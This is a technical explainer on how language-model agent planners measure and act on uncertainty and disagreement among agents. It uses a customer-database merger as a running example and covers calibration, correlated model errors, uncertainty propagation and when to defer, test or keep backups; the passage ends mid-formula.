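# How language model planners should respond to uncertainty and disagreement

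## What a planner can do when it is unsure or its agents disagree

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. A language model agent is a system that adds parts to such a model so that it can act outside the conversation. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example that a language model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can go through the airline's website, fill in the forms and pay. To do this, the agent needs tools (programs the model can call, such as a web search or a database query), a way to read what they return, and a memory of what it has already done.

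Every such system has a planner, the component that chooses the next steps of the task and assigns them to agents or tools. In a simple system the same model plans and carries out the steps, while a larger system may use a separate model that only delegates. Much of the planner's work is routine, but it gets harder when the available information leaves more than one next step open or when its agents return conflicting answers. The planner can then carry on regardless, defer to a person or a stronger model, work in steps that it can undo, rewrite the plan, or have its agents deliberate.

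### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's request into a prompt with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message for the user, which may be a finished answer or a follow-up question. One of the tools updates the task plan, so replanning is an ordinary step in the loop.

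Suppose a company has two customer databases, and an employee tells an agent system to merge them and delete the old one. The planner drafts a plan to read the layout of both databases, match the records that belong to the same customer, copy everything into the new database, and delete the old one. It queries both layouts and observes that the databases use different customer numbers and that the only fields they share are names, postal addresses and email addresses. Since it can't match records by customer number, it replans and adds a step to find another way to tell which records belong together.

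A trajectory is the sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one attempt at a task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state, a_t is the action at step t and o_t is the observation that follows it. They write h_t for the history through step t, which is all the planner has seen of the task when it picks its next action.

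What a planner has seen can differ from the actual state of its environment. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides that state into two parts. One is the log of everything that has passed between agent, user and tools, which the agent can read in full. The other is the state of the system's database, which the agent sees only through tool calls. In the merger, the planner knows what its last query returned, but it may not know what the tables hold now.

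### More than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a preprint later published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as single-agent when one model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it also criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has several model-backed agents that exchange messages or share a memory. The preprint distinguishes four multi-agent layouts. Independent agents send their results to an aggregator and never communicate with each other. A centralised system has an orchestrator that communicates with each agent. Agents in a decentralised system all communicate with each other directly. A hybrid has an orchestrator plus some direct links between agents.

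Anthropic's Research system uses the centralised layout. Its planner is a lead agent that coordinates the work and delegates to subagents running in parallel.

The database merger can use the same layout. The planner asks two agents how to match customers across the databases. One checks the account records, finds the same email addresses in both databases, and reports that a shared email address means the same customer. The other checks the order histories, finds shared email addresses attached to different names and delivery addresses, and reports that some belong to couples or to small firms whose staff use one inbox.

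If the planner merges records that share an email address and the second agent is right, two people's orders end up in one record. If it keeps the records apart and the first agent is right, the same customer appears twice. The last step of the plan deletes the old database.

### What the planner may be unsure of

The request itself may be unclear. The employee did not say whether "merge" meant one record per person or one per paying account. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives a smaller example in which a shopper asks an agent to find a shirt but mentions neither colour nor size. Matsnev's method has the agent report two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty runs from zero, for a fully specified goal, to one, when critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its chosen action moves the task towards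 completion, given its current understanding of the task. A single score would not show whether the agent is unsure because the shop has many similar shirts, which is a reason to proceed carefully, or because the shopper gave no size, which is a reason to ask.

The planner may also be unsure of the state of the world. For example, it may not know whether the sales staff are still adding customers to the old database, or whether its query returned a cached copy from last week. Lin and colleagues list unreliable tools, contradictory search results and partial views of the environment as a separate source of uncertainty, because examining the model more closely does not reduce it. A second query or an independent check can reduce some of this uncertainty, but some comes from randomness in the environment, which *PlanU* (2025) illustrates with a coin toss.

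Even with a clear request and a full view of both databases, the planner may not know whether its method of comparing names will handle misspellings and married names. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge gaps and capability limits as separate sources of an agent's confusion, alongside ambiguous queries. The distinction matters because looking something up can fill a knowledge gap but does not help a model that cannot do the task even when it has the facts.

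Last, the planner may not know what its other agents know or will do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) draws on economics, where a principal gives work to an agent who has information the principal lacks. Subagents have their own prompts, chains of reasoning, and sometimes tools, and the planner doesn't automatically see any of these. In the merger, the planner receives the conclusion "same email, same customer" without necessarily learning which tables the agent opened. It also can't be certain that a third agent hasn't already begun copying records under its own rule.

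Statisticians use an older division between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself that more knowledge would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced by learning more. Lin and colleagues keep both terms but add sources specific to agents. Matsnev recounts a deeper objection by Kirchhof and colleagues. When a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, its uncertainty about what the user wants is irreducible if we consider only the present moment, but reducible if we include the user's future answer. Sorting uncertainty by where the missing information is located mostly avoids this problem, since it at least identifies whom or what the planner could consult.

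### Why agents disagree

Disagreement here means different answers or plans for the same question, whether from several agents or from repeated samples of one model. In the merger, the obvious explanation is that the agents saw different evidence, since one read accounts and the other read orders. *DiscoUQ* (2026) tries to detect this sort of split. Five agents with different roles answer a question independently. When they do not all agree, a model reads their reasoning and scores how much the facts cited by the majority and the minority overlap. It also records whether their reasoning diverges at the initial framing, in the middle, or only at the conclusion.

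Even if both agents had read every table, they could still disagree without disputing any fact, because one takes "customer" to mean a person and the other takes it to mean whoever pays the bill. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which examines agents cooperating on a grid, makes a similar distinction. It counts disagreements over what a cell contains or whether a move is legal as factual, but not disagreements over strategy or over how to ground a shared description such as a row-and-column reference.

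Agents may disagree even when they interpret the goal the same way, because they weigh the same considerations differently. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues this about value-laden tasks such as content moderation, where disagreement may be a stable property of the case rather than a defect in the agents. A vote count doesn't reveal which kind of disagreement produced it, so the paper classifies cases by the agents' reasoning as well as their decisions. It then assigns each class a next step: decide, inquire further, or escalate.

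Answers can also differ by chance. A language model normally draws each token at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *PlanU* treats this variation separately from randomness in the environment. If the first agent were run again on the same records and concluded that a shared email address does not identify a customer, the planner could learn little about the customers from that agent's original disagreement with the second.

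*Doc2CI* (2026), a study of models that write configuration files for automated software builds, gives three possible reasons why one model scores almost perfectly on an input where others score near zero: the models read the task in different but defensible ways, only some of them are capable of it, or the reference answer or the scoring is at fault. The last two are less interesting, but can look much the same as the first from outside. A planner's scoring might be at fault if a crude comparison program reports a conflict between two answers that mean the same thing.

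### The responses side by side

An uncertainty signal is any number or statement taken as evidence that a step or plan may be wrong. It may come from the model's stated confidence, repeated sampling, or other measurements. It has no effect unless the planner acts on it.

| Response | What it takes in | What it gives out | In the database merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The current plan and the history so far | The next action and its observation | The planner adopts one matching rule and starts copying |
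| Defer | The open decision, with enough context for someone else to judge it | A decision from a person or a stronger model | The employee rules on the records that share an email address |
| Work in reversible steps | The planned action and a way of undoing it | A result, with the earlier state still within reach | The planner merges into a copy and leaves both originals alone |
| Rewrite the plan | The plan and the facts it takes for granted | A new plan that checks those facts before relying on them | A comparison of names and delivery addresses now comes before any copying |
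| Deliberate | The agents' answers and their reasons | Revised answers, and a way to choose among them | Each agent reads the other's evidence and answers again |

Clarification and deferral both involve sending a message to a person. In clarification, as Lin and colleagues use the word, the agent only seeks information and keeps control, whereas in deferral the planner passes the decision itself to someone else. The employee might answer a request for clarification with "one record per person" and leave the rest to the planner. If the planner defers, the employee might have to go through the disputed records and settle each one, which is much more work.

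A step is reversible if the planner can undo its effect on the world without unacceptable effort or loss. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to correct, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. Two trajectories can be equally likely to fail but differ in how reversible they are. Reversibility can also depend on the situation in which a command is run. For example, deleting the old database can be undone only if somebody kept a backup, and even then restoring it is tedious.

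Rewriting the plan changes its commitment, meaning how far the plan relies on facts not yet observed, or how much completed work depends on them. The merger plan becomes committed to the email rule once copying begins, and more committed with each record copied. A rewritten plan can state the assumption, such as that people who share an address also share a name, and specify what finding would overturn it.

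Deliberation usually means debate, in which agents read one another's answers and may revise their own over one or more rounds. In a majority vote, the system collects independent answers and takes the most common one. When a single model supplies all the answers, this is called self-consistency. With only two agents on the matching question, a vote would end in a tie, but a debate might bring the order histories to the attention of the agent that never opened them.

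The responses also combine. A planner can merge into a copy while it waits for the employee to reply.

### Three costs

Money is the easiest cost to count. Providers usually charge by the token, so every extra agent, check or round of debate adds to the bill. Long trajectories also add to it. In Codex, Bolin explains, each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so the total text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Reusing stored computation for the unchanged opening of the prompt makes the cost of running the model grow roughly linearly instead.

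Latency is the time until a result, and it depends on the longest chain of steps that must wait for each other. It does not always rise with the cost of the model calls. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* counts model calls and sequential depth separately. If n independent agents each take k reasoning steps, the system makes about n × k calls, but the agents run in parallel, so the wait is about k steps. A debate of d rounds takes about d × n × k calls, and each round must wait for the previous one. Asking a person a question can use very few tokens but delay the task until the next morning.

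The third problem is error propagation, in which an early mistake carries into later steps or into other agents' work. Each action depends on a history that the agent partly wrote. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each step is 99% reliable, steps succeed independently, and nothing repairs a failed step, a trajectory of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, and agents do repair some of their mistakes, so the figure illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how a particular system will perform.

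Errors can also spread between agents. Zhang, Cui and colleagues point out that an agent may treat another agent's doubtful claim as fact. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weak claim can dominate a discussion through repetition, and how a correct minority answer can drop out of it. In the merger, a wrong match would pass into the new database and then into invoices and mailings. Once the old database is gone, no agent can compare the merged record with the two it came from.

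## Measuring uncertainty and disagreement as a plan runs

Before the planner in the database merger copies any records, it can try to estimate its uncertainty about the email rule by checking the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, prompting the model to state its confidence, repeating the same question several times, or comparing several agents' answers. These methods differ considerably in how much computation they require, and none of them directly measures whether the merger will succeed.

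### Signals from one model

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it produced gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to score lower just because they have more tokens, so programs often average over the length. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one position: H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Both measures use probabilities the model already computed while generating the answer, so they need almost no extra computation, but the provider has to expose those probabilities.

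A model's uncertainty about how to word an answer can be high even when its uncertainty about the answer itself is low. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy accounts for this by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other, and computing the entropy over the groups. It is harder to apply to actions, because two differently written database queries can return the same rows, and one query can return different rows an hour later.

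A simple way to measure uncertainty is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model for a probability along with its answer. This works with any model and adds about one line of output per step, but models tend to give high, round numbers that vary with the wording of the request. For a related measure, called P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

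Repeated sampling scores an answer by the share of samples that agree on it. If the planner puts the matching question to one agent ten times and eight answers accept the email rule, the score is 0.8. Taking k samples at each of T steps requires about k × T runs instead of T. Sampling whole trajectories may be impossible, since a run that deletes the old database leaves nothing for the next run to work on.

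A good signal needs both calibration and discrimination. In a calibrated signal, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. But a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is no help in finding its mistakes. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

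Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's repeated samples indicates a correct answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models 50 times per question on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate science questions, collecting 265,000 samples in all. Agreement correlated with correctness in all twelve conditions, but weakly (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). The largest model, gpt-4.1, was the most consistent but no more accurate than the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. At least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. These are 2025 models, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the largest.

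Ding also compared the signals for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals are too wide to tell which signal is best.

### When agents agree

Asking n agents costs about n times as much as asking one, and how useful the extra answers are to the planner depends on how independent the agents are.

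Suppose two agents accept the email rule, each with a calibrated confidence of 80%. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, measured how far this formula overcounts. They ran two-agent debates on five benchmarks, with pairs drawn from fourteen open models, and multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on separate data. A discount of 1 would mean that the two agents' evidence was independent. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median was 0.65, which would lower the 94% above to about 86%. Under one of their fusion methods, the discount reduced calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on token probabilities, and from 0.112 to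 0.063 for stated confidence. The ranking of answers hardly changed.

The agents in that experiment had read each other's reasoning, so some of the overlap came from the exchange itself. But models that have never communicated also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the analysis allowed for those shared features, so a planner that consults the best model from each company may not get independent opinions.

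More recent measurements support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For comparison, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

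How often two models fail together matters, and so does whether they give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes both. Each of two models answers a question five times, which makes 25 pairings. The score is the number of pairings in which both are wrong with the same answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose one model is wrong in four runs and the other in two, always with the same wrong answer. Then 8 pairings share the error and 22 contain at least one, for a score of 0.36. The measure that Kim and colleagues used would give 1, because the two models give the same answer whenever both are wrong. The score of 0.36 is closer to what a planner needs when it uses a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes.

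Using different models is no protection if they all read the same thing. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) had agents read a shared feed of true fragments that invited a false conclusion. More than half accepted the false conclusion, both under majority voting and under review by a judge that could see the original material. The paper suggests that summaries passed between agents should record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. In the merger, three agents could all confirm the email rule from the account table without any of them opening an order history. Unlike a vote count, a record of where each agent looked would show this.

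*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of shared wrong conclusion false consensus and describes two ways it can arise. Agents may have correlated errors from the start because they share a base model, training or prompts, or they may drift towards what the others seem to believe. These causes can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority position after a discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even when the agents had started with different evidence and positions.

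Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two agents give incompatible answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong, however much they have in common. Their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether intervening at that point would improve the result.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated plan

If every step comes with a perfectly calibrated probability of success, a planner might multiply these probabilities, as in the earlier 100-step calculation, to get the chance that the whole plan succeeds. For 20 independent steps at 98% each, this gives 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the steps are not independent, the product can be too high or too low.

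Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. A plan has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the plan succeeds 50% of the time. Now let the first step succeed on heads and the second on tails. The confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the plan never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

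p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The same arithmetic limits the 20-step plan's success rate to between 60% and 98%. The rate is highest if all the failures fall in the same runs. It is lowest if no two failures ever fall in the same run, because each step then spoils a different 2% of runs. A planner can't distinguish these cases using step confidences alone.

What the planner should multiply is the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. Call this q_k for step k, and let p_k be the step's ordinary success rate. Lin and colleagues prove that the product of the p_k differs from the plan's true success rate R by no more than Σ|q_k − p_k|, summed from the second step on, where

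q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

Here R_{k−1} is the chance that every step before k succeeded, and ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and having succeeded at all earlier steps. Setting ρ_k = 0.1 in the 20-step example raises the plan's success rate from 67% to about 74%; the bound on the difference is 11 percentage points. The last factor grows as R_{k−1} falls, so a small correlation matters more late in a long plan.

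The proof treats a failed step as final, so agents that repair their mistakes can do better than any product of step probabilities.

Lin and colleagues also measured the effect on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the number of steps still needed, as calculated by the simulator's built-in expert planner. Over 512 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step success rates at step 20 was 0.490, while the fraction of runs with no incorrect steps was 0.622. By step 50, the product was 0.139 and the fraction was 0.274. The bound held at both points, but at step 50 it allowed an error of 0.757, which is too loose to be very useful.

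In these runs, correlation between step errors made the product of the step confidences too low. So when a planner multiplies its step confidences and the result is too high, the more likely cause is that the confidences themselves are too high. In a companion experiment with chains of four questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per step grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition with measurable correlation between step errors, overconfidence at the individual steps mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

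### Checking the forecast along the way

An alternative to the multiplication is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the calibration of these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome of its run, then groups the pairs from many runs into bins by forecast. The score is the average gap between the mean forecast and the share of successes in each bin, weighted by the number of checkpoints in the bin. It requires labels only for the final outcomes, not for individual steps.

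Pooling all the checkpoints can let forecasts that are too low early in a run cancel out forecasts that are too high later, so Lin and colleagues also report the signed gap at each step. They compute their margins of error by resampling whole runs, because every checkpoint in a run shares one outcome.

The agent's forecasts are then compared with those of a deliberately simple statistical model that sees only the step number and is fitted on other runs. The model isn't given the run's final length, because that is a strong clue to whether the run succeeded. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching for articles, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps were right, compared with 13% of those that hit the six-step limit.

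| Task and model | TC-ECE, stated forecast | TC-ECE, step number only | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA the differences were too uncertain to show which predictor was better. On ALFWorld the step number was clearly better than the forecasts on both measures. Successful runs there finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, so the step number alone indicates a good deal about the outcome. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, and a planner would have done better to ignore them. The comparison somewhat favours the step number, because it was fitted to past outcomes and the forecasts were not. However, fitting the forecasts in the same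 way corrected only their calibration, and they still ranked runs worse than the step number did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, against 66% for Qwen, but its forecasts were worse calibrated, at 0.248. The forecasts did rank its runs better than the step number, which gave the planner almost no information because the runs averaged only 2.7 steps. Stated confidence therefore adds information only in some cases, and a developer has to test it on the task at hand.

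In all four configurations, the forecasts became more overconfident towards the end of a run. Qwen's HotpotQA forecasts went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth. Overconfidence is a problem at that stage because there is little room left for correction. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models put their confidence in that action at about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Only 10% of them for Qwen and 8% for Llama went on to succeed, because the detour had used up the steps.

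### Passing uncertainty from agent to agent

An agent can also misinterpret a confidence figure it receives from another agent. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes producing an uncertainty signal from its later use by another component, perhaps for a different decision. For example, the agent that read the account records may report 90% confidence that it read them correctly. The planner would be wrong to treat this as a 90% chance that the email rule is safe, because the figure covers only the reading of the records and not the rule's effect on customers.

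Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, offer a way to carry doubt along with the messages. They draw a run as a graph in which each output is a node and an arrow leads from every message to the outputs that used it. Each output v has a local uncertainty u, which can come from token probabilities or from the model's stated confidence. The agent also reports how far it accepted each incoming message p, as a number α between 0 and 1. The chance that the output is wrong is then

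r_v = 1 − (1 − u_v) × Π(1 − α_pv r_p),

with the product running over all the messages it used. In words, the output is right only if the agent made no mistake of its own and took over none from others. The system can update the figure as each message arrives, without repeating the run.

One of their cases shows the rule at work. Four painters work 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter put in. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divide this by four and get 47.25, with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.30. A third gets 189, with an uncertainty of 0.05. The summarising agent accepts the two wrong messages at 0.90 each and the right one at only 0.30, answers 47.25, and puts its own uncertainty at 0.10. The rule gives

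1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.469.

This is a much better warning than 0.10, although a planner that stepped in only above 50% would still have let the answer through.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule with open models from 4 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, medical questions and code, in three team layouts. For final answers, the median relative gain over local uncertainty was 7.32% in AUROC and 41.36% in the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly discarding the most uncertain answers first removes errors. For intermediate agents, the average gains were 6.10% and 47.58%. The relative gains in the rejection ratio overstate the improvement, because the ratio often started near zero. In one coding condition it rose more than eightfold, from 0.014 to 0.117, while AUROC rose from 0.511 to 0.583. The best cases showed substantial gains. For example,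 Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791 on medical questions in a chain of agents. In a few conditions, the rule performed worse than local uncertainty.

The agents report their own acceptance scores, but the scores were fairly reliable. When a message was wrong, the receiving agent repeated the error in 5% of cases where it reported the lowest acceptance and in 97% where it reported the highest. The scores were not always needed, since setting every α to 1 in the medical chain still gave an AUROC of 0.785.

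One weakness of the rule is its assumption that errors are independent. The two wrong agents in the painters case made the same mistake, and the rule counts it twice. Together they contribute about 0.40 to the risk, but they would contribute 0.27 if their errors always coincided. The rule also gives no credit for confirmation. Accepting a message can only raise r_v or leave it unchanged, even if the sender checked the answer independently. The rule tracks inherited doubt, so a planner needs another measure to judge how much weight to give agreement.

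Agents can also remove errors from what they receive. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked false or unsupported claims through 500 chains of two or three agents, on ten topics including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split each of the 1,250 answers into individual claims, which they scored by comparing them with reference facts and having a language model judge them.

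In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score (lower is better) fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. This may be partly because an agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened, 7.3% got worse, and 15.2% were deleted or "overcorrected", which includes true claims that a later agent distorted or dropped.

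The chain also may not be the only cause of the improvement. The study used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. LLaMA's average score over all its answers matches the third agent's to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the first agents' just as exactly. It seems that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always third, so the improvement may be due as much to the change of model as to the reviewing. A single agent that looked up documents before answering had a hallucination score of 0.333 and a factual accuracy of 0.798, higher than the three-agent chain's. For the merger, this suggests that having one agent read the order histories may do more good than passing the email rule through two more agents that haven't read them.

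## Choosing the response by what it would change

The simplest way to act on an uncertainty signal is to set a threshold. The planner continues while the estimated risk of failure is below, say, 50%, and asks, defers or stops when it is higher. This assumes that these responses help more as the risk rises, which often isn't true.

### Equal risk, different prospects

At noon during the merger, the planner is about to copy records under the email rule, and both databases are intact. By three o'clock it has merged the records and deleted the old database, and nobody kept a backup. The chance that the rule is wrong is 20% at both times. Asking the employee at noon could still prevent the damage. Asking at three takes just as much of the employee's time and can't bring the old records back. A planner that asks whenever the chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold would ask at both times or at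 neither.

Recalibrating the score does not help. If past mergers show that rules with a stated risk of 20% turn out wrong 30% of the time, the planner can change both figures to 30%, but they are still equal. More generally, a recalibration that maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the states in the same order, so any threshold on the new score picks out the same states as some threshold on the old one.

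Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make this argument and compare the available actions instead. Let Q_a(h) be the expected result of taking action a after history h, with all costs subtracted. The intervention advantage of an intervention i is

A_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h).

A failure score is informative only about Q_continue. The sign of A_i determines whether the planner should continue or intervene. If the planner can also stop, it has to compare all the Q values, since a handoff may be better than continuing but worse than stopping.

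A threshold on risk is sometimes the right rule. Lin and colleagues trace this rule to a 1970 result by Chow about a classifier that must either answer or abstain at a fixed penalty λ. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and occurs with probability r, the advantage of abstaining is r − λ. This advantage rises with r, so the classifier should abstain whenever r is above λ. An agent's situation is different once the penalty for intervening or the effect of intervening changes during the task, as it does when the planner deletes a database.

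### The merger in figures

The figures in this example are invented. The email rule is right with probability 0.8. A right merge is worth 100 and a wrong one −400. Keeping a copy of both databases subtracts 6 but raises the value of a wrong merge to −20, because someone can repair the records later. If the planner finds out before merging that the rule is wrong, it can use a slower matching method worth 60.

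| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the email rule | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 | 0 |
| Keep a copy, then merge | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 − 6 | 70 |
| Ask the employee first | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − cost of asking | 92 − cost of asking |
| Test the rule first | 0.8 × 100 + 0.18 × 60 − 0.02 × 400 − 4 | 78.8 |
| Keep a copy and test the rule | 0.8 × 100 + 0.18 × 60 − 0.02 × 20 − 4 − 6 | 80.4 |
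| Debate without new information, then keep a copy | 70 − 8 | 62 |

The calculation for asking assumes the employee knows the answer. The test costs 4, catches a wrong rule 90% of the time and never rejects a right one. If it also rejected a right rule 10% of the time, the planner would sometimes use the slower method needlessly, and testing with a copy would be worth 77.2 instead of 80.4.

Because carrying on is worth 0, each value in the table is also the intervention advantage of that response. Asking beats keeping a copy only if the burden of asking is less than 22, which is the value of the employee's answer to a planner that would otherwise keep a copy. Asking beats testing and keeping a copy only if the burden is less than 11.6. It may be that low for an employee at the next desk, but probably isn't for one who is away until Monday.

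Comparing a response only with carrying on isn't enough, as the debate shows. Debating and then keeping a copy has an advantage of 62, but keeping a copy without debating has an advantage of 70, so the debate lowers the advantage by 8. A debate that brought out new information could make up for that loss. If it exposed a wrong rule with probability q, it would add 0.2 × 80 × q, or 16q, because the planner would get 60 instead of −20. The debate would be worth holding only if it exposed a wrong rule more than half the time. Even if it always did, the total would be 78, which is still less than testing with a copy would give.

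Calibration matters here because the planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If the email rule were right only 60% of the time, merging with a copy would be worth 46. The planner would then do better to use the slower method from the start, assuming that method is worth 60 whether or not the rule is right. Merging without a copy is better than merging with one only if the rule is more than 98.4% likely to be right.

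A planner seldom has a table like this. It may have a reasonable estimate of the 0.8, but it also needs an estimate of each response's effect, and a failure score is a poor substitute for that.

### What a failure score picks up

A coding agent may fail because the task is hard, the model is weak, or that particular run went badly. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, point out that these causes call for different responses. A hard task is a reason to stop or ask a person, a weak model is a reason to switch to a stronger one, and only a bad run is a reason to retry.

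They illustrate the problem with a made-up model that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score that records only whether a task is hard predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90. But 90% of the failures are on hard tasks, where a retry succeeds 10% of the time. The score doesn't flag the failures on easy tasks, although a retry would fix 90% of them.

Real coding agents behaved much like this. Shi and Assunção studied 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Among runs still going after 20 steps, the share of other models that failed the same problem predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, without any information about the run itself. Predictors based on the run's trajectory reached about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable once the analysis included the problem's difficulty and the model's overall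 ability. Retries could still help, because in a separate dataset where two older Llama models attempted each problem several times, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between runs of the same model on the same problem. The trajectory predictors were fairly simple, so a better one might find signs of a bad run that they missed.

Even a very accurate failure predictor can do harm if the agent responds badly to being interrupted. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. On HotpotQA, the set of search questions from the previous section, the agent model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time on its own. With the critic, its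 best success rate was 38.5%. GLM-4.7 was unaffected under the best of the four set-ups, and Qwen-3-8B lost about two points.

The explanation is a matter of counting. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

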